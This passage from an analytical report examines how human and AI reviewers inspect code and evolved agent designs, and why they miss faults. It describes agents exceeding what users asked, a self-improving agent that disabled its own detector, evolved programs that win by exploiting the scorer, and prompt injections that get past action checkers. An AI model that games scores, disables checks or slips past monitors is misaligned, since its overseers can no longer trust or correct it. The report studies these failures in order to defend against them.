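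People outside Anthropic also report having more code to review. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. These are the respondents' own estimates, and people with strong opinions about AI code may have been more likely to answer.

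### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compares 72 reviews by 29 developers. They reviewed six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, in which the researchers had planted faults. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch and another third from a review by GPT-4. They started the last third from a list of every planted fault, which they believed an AI had written.

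The GPT-4 reviews contained 42 percent of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50 percent, the same as developers without any help. They kept most of GPT-4's comments, concentrated on the lines those comments referred to and found hardly any other planted faults. Developers who received the complete list of planted faults usually reported everything on it. According to Yang and colleagues, the AI reviews in this experiment helped developers find more minor problems, but did not help with serious ones or save time.

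Current AI reviewers would find more of the faults than GPT-4 did, but people may then trust the reviewer more and look less carefully for what it missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues measured this effect more directly in breast-cancer screening. In *Automation bias in action*, they tracked the eyes of ten experienced mammogram readers, who read cases first without AI and later with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in a set of 60 cases, the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The readers also looked at these cases slightly less closely.

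The AI's false alarms did less damage than its missed cancers. When the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers raised fewer false alarms than they had without AI. Readers can check an area the AI has marked, but a cancer it misses has no mark to draw their attention. The same probably applies to code, so an AI reviewer's clean report needs at least as much suspicion as its warnings. The size of the effect may differ in practice, since two thirds of the test cases were cancers, a far higher share than in real screening.

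Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

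Trębacz has already seen people at OpenAI start to rely on the AI reviewer to verify code. In the talk on verifying code, Trębacz warns that they could take its approval to mean the code is safe to deploy. Trębacz says the problem is not yet prominent, but the company needs to keep monitoring it.

### Why evolved code is harder to read

A search keeps code that scores well, and unused code usually doesn't lower the score. In the reviews Bacchelli and Bird studied, 55 of the 570 comments asked the author to remove unnecessary or unused code. No one asks for this during a search like ALMA, so old patches can stay in a design and pass to its descendants.

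A patch can also turn working code into a dead branch. In this invented example, the meta agent has added a better way to choose rules for the shop's support agent:

```python
def find_rules(task):
    try:
        # improved ranking by topic
        return rank_by_topic(task)
    except Exception:
        return rules.all()
```

Suppose `rank_by_topic` looks for a field that does not exist. The first version crashed, so the meta agent made it catch the error. The function now fails silently every time and returns all the rules. An inspector could spend half an hour studying a ranking method that has never worked. The comment, which the meta agent also wrote, makes the failure harder to notice. A log of which lines ran during testing would quickly reveal the failure, although a line that never ran in a test may still run in use.

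Many details of an evolved program have no particular reason behind them, so a reviewer who wonders why a threshold is 0.7 may not find an explanation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that repeating the prompt behind a breakthrough almost never produced the same program, but typically recovered much of the score with a different one. Searches also repeated work they had earlier discarded, and much of what they did late in a run was adjust numbers.

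A reviewer also can't tell from the overall score of a five-layer memory design which layers help. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) points out the same problem for the model proposing the next change, which has trouble interpreting a long program with a single overall score.

The people who understand the task best may be unable to read the code. *EvoMaestro* (2026) notes that scientists and engineers can judge the ideas in their field but may need help connecting those ideas to the generated code and its results. At the shop, the person who knows the refund policy may not be a programmer, so a programmer could run the module, collect the rules it writes and give them to that person to judge.

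Evolved programs do not always become bloated. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports median growth of only 4 to 16 lines in its experiments, and 36 to 45 percent of accepted edits did not lengthen the program. These programs solved mathematical optimization problems, so agent components may grow differently. A short program can also be confusing. In ALMA's MiniHack design, the trouble came from two functions that used the same symbol with different meanings.

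### A reading budget

ALMA's search produced 43 designs. If each were 500 lines long, a person reading all of them at the pace supported by Kemerer and Paulk would need

43 × 500 / 200 = 107.5 hours

Fagan advises against more than two two-hour sessions per day. With four hours of reading a day, one person would need 27 working days, and might still miss almost half of the faults. Other rates give very different totals:

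| Method | Lines per hour | Person-hours for 43 designs |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, fastest pace recommended in the Cisco study | 500 | 43 |
| One reader, pace supported by Kemerer and Paulk | 200 | 107.5 |
| Fagan's team of four, insurance program | 709 preparing, 539 meeting | 281 |
| Fagan's team of four, operating-system code | 125 preparing, 150 meeting | 1,261 |

These totals exclude repairs and review of the repaired code. Learned components could take even longer to review, because the reader has no author to ask and has to work out which parts of the code are active.

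### Measures that help

Shorter changes leave the inspector less code to read. If every design after the first changed only 100 lines, the inspector would have 4,700 lines to read, which takes 23.5 hours at 200 lines per hour. To keep changes this short, the owners of the search would have to make the meta agent edit an existing design instead of rewriting it. The inspector would also need to look at the unchanged code around each edit, since a new function can conflict with an old one.

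*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis of agents' pull requests in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. This is only weak evidence about inspection, because human reviewers may reject a large change without finding a fault in it. The paper also cites a study which found that most rejected pull requests had no comment on any specific line.

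Written reasons give the inspector something to check. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted authors to explain what a change was for and how they had tested it. In the Cisco study, authors added notes for the reviewer in about 15 percent of reviews, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. The researchers concluded that the authors had found many of their own mistakes while writing the notes. The notes could instead have made reviewers less critical, but in the 300 such reviews the researchers read, reviewers argued with the notes and thought about other parts of the program. A meta agent may not catch its own mistakes by writing notes, and a wrong explanation can mislead the reader.

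The inspector should also write down their reasons, including which data flows they traced and which tests they ran. Fagan's moderator had to write a report within a day of the meeting and make sure the programmer resolved every error in it. Written reasons make it harder to approve a design without reading it, though neither Fagan nor Rahman and colleagues tested whether they help reviewers find more faults.

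Owners can test whether inspectors are paying attention by inserting known faults into copies of some designs, mixing the copies with the real designs and counting how many of the planted faults the inspectors report. If an inspector finds 10 of 20 planted faults, the estimated recall is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 30 to 70 percent. Even this rough estimate is better than none. The planted faults should resemble real ones, such as the edit that disabled the detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the altered copies must stay out of the archive.

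Warning people about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases. Half of them received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. After statistical adjustment, their scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other half's. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the bias.

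A warning about the specific case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in half of the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on evaluations by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, but they saw both kinds of information together, so either one could have caused the improvement.

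Fagan observed that most teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after a different activity, which supports switching tasks during the day to reduce fatigue. But moving inspectors to a different system every week could do harm, because reviewers who know the files find subtler faults. A reasonable compromise is to keep one inspector on the same system for a long time and regularly add a second who has not seen it before.

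## Combining AI and human review

One person can read 43 designs in about a month. If a search produces 1,000, the team running it has to decide which designs people read, whether they see the AI reviewer's report first, and whose verdict counts when the two disagree. Even with the same AI and human reviewers, these choices can change the number of missed faults more than tenfold.

### Four arrangements

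The owners could use the AI reviewer as a filter, so that people see only the designs it flags. Filtering saves most of the reading, but people never see a fault that the AI missed. They may also dismiss a correct flag, especially if most flags are false alarms.

In assisted reading, a person reads every design alongside the AI's report, which can influence what they notice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found only 16 they had missed without it. Their false alarms also fell from 124 to 53, so the AI had made them more reluctant to call anything suspicious.

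In separate reading, the person and the AI examine every design without seeing each other's verdict, and either can block it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score was enough to send the case to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist was worried. The three readers together did better than the usual two. But separate reading saves no human time, and it still fails when the person and the AI miss the same fault.

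The arrangement that requires the least human work is auditing, in which the AI accepts or rejects every design and people check a sample of its decisions afterward. By then, a faulty design may already be in use or have descendants in the archive. If faulty designs are rare, a small sample will usually contain none.

### The arrangements compared on 1,000 designs

Suppose 20 of 1,000 designs are faulty. The AI reviewer finds 90 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound designs. People find 80 percent of the faults in the designs they read.

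With filtering, the AI flags 18 faulty designs and 49 sound ones, so people read 67. On average, they recognize 14.4 of the 18 faulty designs and clear the other 3.6 despite the correct flags. Including the 2 that the AI missed, an average of 5.6 faulty designs get through.

With separate reading, a fault goes undetected only if both the AI and people miss it. The AI misses 2 faults. If people's mistakes are independent of the AI's, they miss 20 percent of those 2, so 0.4 faults go undetected on average. But faults that are hard for the AI to find may also be hard for people. If people miss 60 percent of the faults that the AI misses, 1.2 go undetected on average.

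The table assumes 500 lines per design and a reading speed of 200 lines per hour.

| Arrangement | Designs people read | Hours of reading | Faults let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, and people can clear a flag | 67 | 168 | 5.6 |
| AI alone, and every flag blocks | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate reading, independent mistakes | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.4 |
| Separate reading, people miss 60% of the AI's misses | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1.2 |

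Filtering lets more faults through than the AI does alone, because people who see only flagged designs can remove flags but not add them. Removing flags rescues sound designs, which matters if one of the 49 is the best in the search. Otherwise, the owners could discard flagged designs or send them back to the meta agent for repair. A person who clears a flag should have evidence, such as a test showing that the reported fault doesn't occur.

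Anthropic found the same effect when the second reviewer was an AI. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that decides whether the company's coding agent may carry out an action. A fast first stage missed 6.6 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which reconsiders only the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent.

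Separate reading catches the most faults but takes 2,500 hours. If human and AI mistakes are independent, it catches 1.6 more faults than blocking every design the AI flags, or one extra fault per 1,560 hours or so. If people miss 60 percent of the faults the AI misses, it catches only 0.8 more, or one per 3,125 hours. Separate reading also blocks more sound designs. If people also wrongly flag 5 percent of them, independently of the AI, the number blocked rises from 49 to about 96.

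Auditing would catch very little here. The AI accepts 933 designs, of which 2 are faulty, and a random sample of 50 has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### The joint miss rate

When either reviewer can block a design, a fault gets through only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = (AI's miss rate) × (people's miss rate on the faults the AI missed)

In the example, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent if the AI's and people's mistakes are independent, and 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent if people miss 60 percent of what the AI misses. People's overall miss rate is 20 percent in both cases, so we can't tell from it which case applies. It only sets an upper limit, because the joint miss rate can't exceed either reviewer's own miss rate.

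An owner who wants to know what human reviewers add to AI review should test them on planted faults that the AI missed, without showing them the AI's verdicts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains enough figures to calculate a joint miss rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the experimenters recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the automated checker on the same commands. The table shows how many of these commands different rules would have stopped.

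| Rule | Commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides | 143 | 13.6% |
| The AI decides | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both must object | 137 | 13.0% |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the AI missed. That is a miss rate of 95 percent, compared with their 86 percent overall. Adding human review therefore lowered the miss rate only from 11.0 percent with the AI alone to 10.4 percent (0.110 × 0.948). People were about a third as likely to stop a command the AI had missed as one it had caught, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the AI and the reviewers.

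The last row of the table shows what a filter would achieve if users could approve anything the AI flagged and were no more attentive than the testers in the experiment. Users would probably be more attentive, because they'd see far fewer requests. The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These testers were answering routine requests while working on something else, not inspecting code, and a mistake in the test environment could not damage their own projects. Someone with two hours to read a memory module should do much better. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, but its usage data suggest that people are more critical when they get a more substantial question. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that its coding agent presents for approval and only 3 percent of its requests to run a command,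 though some of the rejected plans may not have been what the user wanted.

### CriticGPT and the people who used it

OpenAI tested AI-assisted code review when its models were much weaker. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write comments on faulty code. To create training data, contractors put subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Other comments on the same code could then be checked against the known bug.

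Contractors with a median of five years of Python experience also reviewed programs themselves, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. In some reviews, the contractors started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete, and they could add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often.

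On bugs that people had caught in earlier work, these teams wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than contractors alone. People mostly improved the AI's precision rather than its recall, as one would expect, since they mainly deleted comments. The programs were short and each fit in a single file, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that depend on the rest of an agent.

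CriticGPT was also useful for checking work that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran the trained model on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, leaving out the search step that the full system uses to choose among possible reviews. When the model reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with its comments, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. When a second contractor rerated flawless answers without CriticGPT, the rating dropped substantially in only 6 percent of cases. The two groups of answers were different because CriticGPT had chosen which ones to recheck, but a second reviewer needs to make that choice well. Running an AI reviewer on designs that people have approved takes no extra human time unless it reports a problem.

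### Experiments on other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks. It reports differences in standard deviations to make different measures, such as diagnosis scores and forecasting errors, comparable. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

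When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments with the same design showed both patterns. In recognizing birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

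In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore apply mainly to assisted reading and provide little evidence about separate reading in which either the person or the AI can block.

The size of the average loss is less certain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), with almost entirely new studies, all using generative AI. In the October 2026 results, they again found that AI helped people, by 0.53 standard deviations, and that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less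 data. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

Combinations of people and AI did better in the newer studies when each handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, it fits the idea of having the AI trace data flows through the shop's memory module while a person judges its refund rules.

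*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. A person with the final word improves on the AI's accuracy only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In Anthropic's experiment, a person with the final word would have corrected 6 of the AI's mistakes and introduced 800. Campagner and colleagues also found, in medical examples, that when the AI is much better than the person, the person may stop correcting it even when it is wrong. They call this a dominance trap.

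Accuracy is a poor goal for an inspection, though, because it counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed fault. In the example with 1,000 designs, the AI alone makes 51 mistakes, of which 49 are false alarms and 2 are missed faults. Separate reading makes about 96 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms, but it misses fewer faults.

People and AI also tend to make similar mistakes outside code. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. This matters most to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If the errors are negatively correlated, that person can find a way to use the AI's answer that is sure to help on average. If they are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a benefit only if the AI is good enough, or their own judgment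 poor enough, to make up for the overlap.

Byun and Wilder also asked the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed, which reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. An inspector could similarly give an AI reviewer a list of faults that people often overlook, such as code that never runs or a conflict between two distant functions.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

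Another kind of filter sends people the cases the AI is unsure about, rather than the ones it thinks are faulty. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from AI answers. An AI fact-checker judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate. It took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

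The AI was correct on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was correct on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, people were correct 71.3 percent of the time and the AI only 60.5 percent. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised the overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent cutoff because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

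The study also tested ten ways of helping the human reviewers. When reviewers saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. But as reviewers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more suggestive kinds of help made them perform worse. An arrangement that works at first therefore needs testing again later.

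A filter based on confidence misses confident mistakes. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and no person saw about 125 of them because the AI was confident. An AI reviewer that is confident in a faulty memory design would likewise pass it without human review.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Coding agents already combine AI and human review on a large scale, though the review covers single actions rather than whole components. OpenAI's agent Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in one part of the computer and run local commands. It must ask permission for anything else, such as connecting to a website. Until April 2026, users could either answer these requests themselves or give the agent full access.

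Constant approval requests made the system less safe because many users grew tired of answering them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users approved commands without understanding them or switched to full access. Others wrote a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program.

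With Auto-review in Codex, a separate agent decides whether an action may leave the sandbox. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex can look for a safer way to continue. Repeated refusals stop the session.

OpenAI illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and asked the user about the remaining 3. Without Auto-review, a user would have answered 720 requests instead of 3.

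OpenAI measured recall mainly on artificial cases, because really dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent went too far while trying to help, and 99.3 percent of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. Including attacks that delete or alter data lowers the second figure to 90.2 percent, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions not serious enough to refuse. On a harder set, Auto-review objected to at least one action in 96.1 percent of cases.

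If all 7 refusals were correct and recall on real actions were also 90.3 percent, the expected number of dangerous actions among the 713 approved would be slightly less than one. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone checked those 713.

Auto-review did less well in an outside test. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with hidden instructions, and reported that the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.0 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. By those figures, Auto-review stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the system, and Anthropic is a competitor, but the gap between 70 and 99.3 percent shows how much a recall figure can depend on the test.

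Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system like Auto-review to offer guarantees, and their own testers misled it into approving commands. It also isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine had no known hidden intentions, but it edited its own code inside the sandbox, so a reviewer that checks only actions leaving the sandbox would not have seen the edit.

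Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it that a deletion is safe. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool output, the checker did worse on the real cases of agents going too far. This supports having one AI reviewer examine a learned component's design without the meta agent's comments. In most of its remaining misses, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

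### A randomized trial in breast-cancer screening

The best evidence that combining AI and human review can work in everyday use comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software rated each mammogram's risk, and one radiologist read those rated low or intermediate while two read those rated high. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

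Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Radiologists had less reading to do in the AI group. That group also had slightly fewer cancers found between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial combined assisted reading with routing, because a person still read every image and the AI selected which ones a second person would also read. Its good result is compatible with the experiments in which AI made radiologists overlook cancers. The trial measured the overall effect of the arrangement, and the extra cancers found with AI may have outweighed any that radiologists missed because they trusted it. Also, at least half the cases in the experiments were cancers, whereas fewer than 1 percent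 of the women in the trial had cancer.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study covering 2,033 cancers, suggests why combining AI and human review could help. With the AI set to match the radiologists who read each image first, the AI found 1,292 cancers and the radiologists 1,291. But the AI found 126 of the cancers that surfaced after a clear screening result, while the radiologists found only 39. The radiologists found more of the others, 1,252 against 1,166. Following up every case that either one flagged would therefore have found at least 1,378 cancers, or 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for either alone.

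This result is hard to transfer from mammograms to learned components. A missed cancer usually becomes known within a few years, so hospitals can measure how many their readers miss, but nobody may ever notice that a support agent gives too many refunds. There is also no large collection of learned components with confirmed faults on which to train and test a reviewer. Finally, a search tends to keep the faults that its reviewer misses, whereas tumors do not adapt to screening software.

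The comparison group was also unusually good, because two specialists read every woman's images. Much of the saving from AI came from using one specialist instead of two. Most learned components have at best one human reader. Going from one reader to none is a much bigger step, and the trial provides no evidence for it.

### Deciding which designs a person should read

At more than 1,500 hours per extra fault, the owners of the 1,000 designs can't justify separate reading for everything. They can reserve it for designs where a missed fault would be extremely costly. Four questions are useful for sorting the designs:

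- Severity: how much harm could the design do if it has a fault?
- Reversibility: could the owners undo that harm?
- Novelty: does the design use data, tools or connections that no approved design has used?
- Disagreement: do the reviewers, or repeated runs of the same reviewer, reach different verdicts?

The table turns these questions into a rule for the online shop. If a design fits several rows, the highest one applies.

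| Design | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Could do serious harm that nobody can undo | Sends customers' addresses to an outside company | AI and a person read separately, and either can block |
| Could do serious but reversible harm, or does something new | Can change the refund limit for the first time | The AI reads everything, and a person reads the new part and the code connected to it |
| Reviewers disagree | Two AI reviewers differ on whether a rule breaks the refund policy | A person sees the rule, the policy and test results, but not the verdicts |
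| Everything else | Sorts old cases by date instead of rating | The AI decides, every flag blocks, and people audit a sample |

Disagreement ranks below severity because it can't reveal a mistake that the reviewers share. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for copying historical documents in which people see only the entries on which two models differ, so the system accepts a wrong entry without human review when both models agree on it. If the models' mistakes were independent, the rate of such errors would be at most the product of the models' error rates, or 1 percent for two models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time. But language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is not enough to justify releasing customers' addresses.

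The meta agent should not influence which row applies, because a wrong classification would let a design avoid human review. A script can do much of the sorting based on the permissions the runtime grants. For example, any design that can both read order records and use the network would go in the top row, regardless of its description.

The rule also needs a limit on repeated attempts. Suppose the meta agent keeps resubmitting a faulty design with small changes, and the AI reviewer has a 10 percent chance of missing the fault each time. Over three independent attempts, the chance that the reviewer misses it at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Anthropic's checker for its coding agent returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A search could similarly send a design to a person if the reviewer has already rejected three close variants of it.

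AI companies already use parts of such a rule for ordinary code and agent actions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's checkers both treat severity and reversibility as central, and look for things like leaked secrets and deleted data. For important changes to systems in use, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

Anthropic decides how to review changes to its own products partly by where the code is. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two members of the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent said that an AI reviewer examines every pull request. The most critical parts of the program also have a designated owner who must approve every change. For less central parts, the AI increasingly does the whole review. This is close to the top and bottom rows of the table, although neither company describes sending a case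 to a person because two reviewers disagreed.

The Claude Code team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then stopped requiring human review for files where the AI was catching "100% of the issues". But that figure can include only issues that someone found, so the AI could score 100 percent even if both it and the human reviewers missed a considerable share of the same faults.

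When one of those faults later causes an incident, the team adds the pull request responsible to a set of tests for the AI reviewer. Learning from misses can also help with new cases. The AI safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic some attacks that Anthropic's action checker had missed. Anthropic improved the checker, and Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of these, the improved checker caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. The owners of a search could learn from misses without waiting for an incident by recording which planted faults get past both the AI and the human reviewers.

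## Inspecting hundreds of designs from one search

The designs in a real search are connected, although the comparison of review arrangements assumed that the 1,000 designs were independent. The owners pick designs by score, later designs copy code from earlier ones, and the meta agent may see what the reviewers decided. An inspector who ignores these links can approve a bad design even after examining every design carefully.

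### How selection concentrates faults

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 designs are faulty, and that the fault is objective hacking, which raises the score, so that four of the 20 reach the top ten. Faulty designs then make up 2 percent of the whole archive but 40 percent of the top ten, the only designs that anyone would consider using. If an AI reviewer has 90 percent recall and its misses are independent, it has a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of missing at least one of the four.

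Approvals are also less reliable for top-ranked designs. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of sound designs, an approved design drawn at random from the archive has a 0.2 percent chance of being faulty. For an approved design from the top ten, the chance is 6.6 percent, about 30 times as high. Flags are more reliable in the top ten, where about 92 percent are correct, compared with 27 percent in the whole archive. People should therefore be much more reluctant to dismiss a flag on a leading design.

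Real searches can be worse than this example. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 logged runs in which a model evolved programs for five tasks. On a task that required scheduling 300 transactions, the top program scored five times as high as the best program from the model's independent attempts, without evolution, but it had scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so someone who read the top ten would have seen only that exploit.

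When faults are copies of one another, a reviewer's misses are not independent. If the four faulty designs in the top ten share one exploit, the reviewer will probably recognize it in all of them or in none. The chance of letting at least one through may then fall from 34 percent to about 10 percent, but if the reviewer misses the exploit, all four designs get through.

To find the exploits, Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and reran a program only if its score would have beaten the best score that had survived the check so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. That is roughly the expected number, because 200 scores in random order set a new record 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9 times on average. For 1,000 scores the average is only 7.5. A run full of exploits needs many more checks, because each copy of an exploit appears to set a new record until the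 check rejects it.

The method depends on having the right check. For the transactions, it was enough to count how many a program had scheduled. In another task, the programs planned data transfers, and the scorer calculated the cost from prices that a program could submit itself. Rerunning a program that submitted a false price reproduced that price exactly. Oved and colleagues caught the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

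### Overfitting that held-out tests miss

A design can also reach the top by overfitting to the search tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a harness's improvement comes from overfitting. An AI agent looks for shortcuts in the winning harness, disables each one with the smallest possible change, and runs the harness again. The drop in score is the part of the improvement due to overfitting. The agent also gives the original harness as much computation as the new one uses, to see how much of the improvement comes from trying more often. A person checks the agent's plan at both steps.

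In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54 percent of the gain and extra computation for another 14 percent. The 54 percent is a lower limit, because the agent removes only the shortcuts it finds. In four of the five experiments on repairing software, for example, it found no overfitting, yet two of the harnesses from those four experiments did worse than the original on new tasks.

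Held-out tests did not reveal some of the shortcuts the agent found. In a set of multiple-choice math questions, one option often stated that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. Whenever this option appeared in the search questions, it was the right answer. Three search methods found this pattern, which also held in the test questions. One harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this option, but only 22 of the other 71. On ALFWorld, one of the games used in ALMA, a harness got a perfect score on the search tasks without ever calling its language model. It used fixed rules and a table of where household objects usually are. The evolved ALFWorld harnesses also scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks, because those tasks followed the same patterns.

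An inspector who read a 503-line harness that never calls its model would notice the problem. But if good held-out results were enough for approval, nobody would have a reason to read it.

Some searches find improvements that carry over to new tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports gains of up to 15.4 percentage points on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks tested. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little benefit on command-line tasks, but a gain of 80 percent over a simpler search on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. A high score is therefore a reason to read a design sooner, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong with the design.

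### Searching against an adversary

If reviewers look only at the finished designs, the search may spend most of its budget improving an exploit. It seems sensible to inspect designs during the search and tell the meta agent what is wrong with them. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) is the most developed example. It designs teams of agents that should stay safe even if one member turns malicious.

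The method is a game between two AI models. A meta agent proposes a team, including each agent's instructions, its tools and the other agents it can talk to. An adversary then picks one agent, replaces its instructions with malicious ones and runs the team. It does this 25 times, learning from its most successful attacks. The meta agent sees the five strongest attacks and revises the design. The search tries to maximize

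quality without an attack + η × safety under the strongest attacks found

where η, set to 1, is the weight given to safety. A judge model rates both quality and safety from 1 to 5.

The search started from teams that already had common safeguards, such as restricted access to tools. The table shows their safety ratings and those of the best teams the search found.

| Task | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, attacked | Best team found, attacked |
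|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
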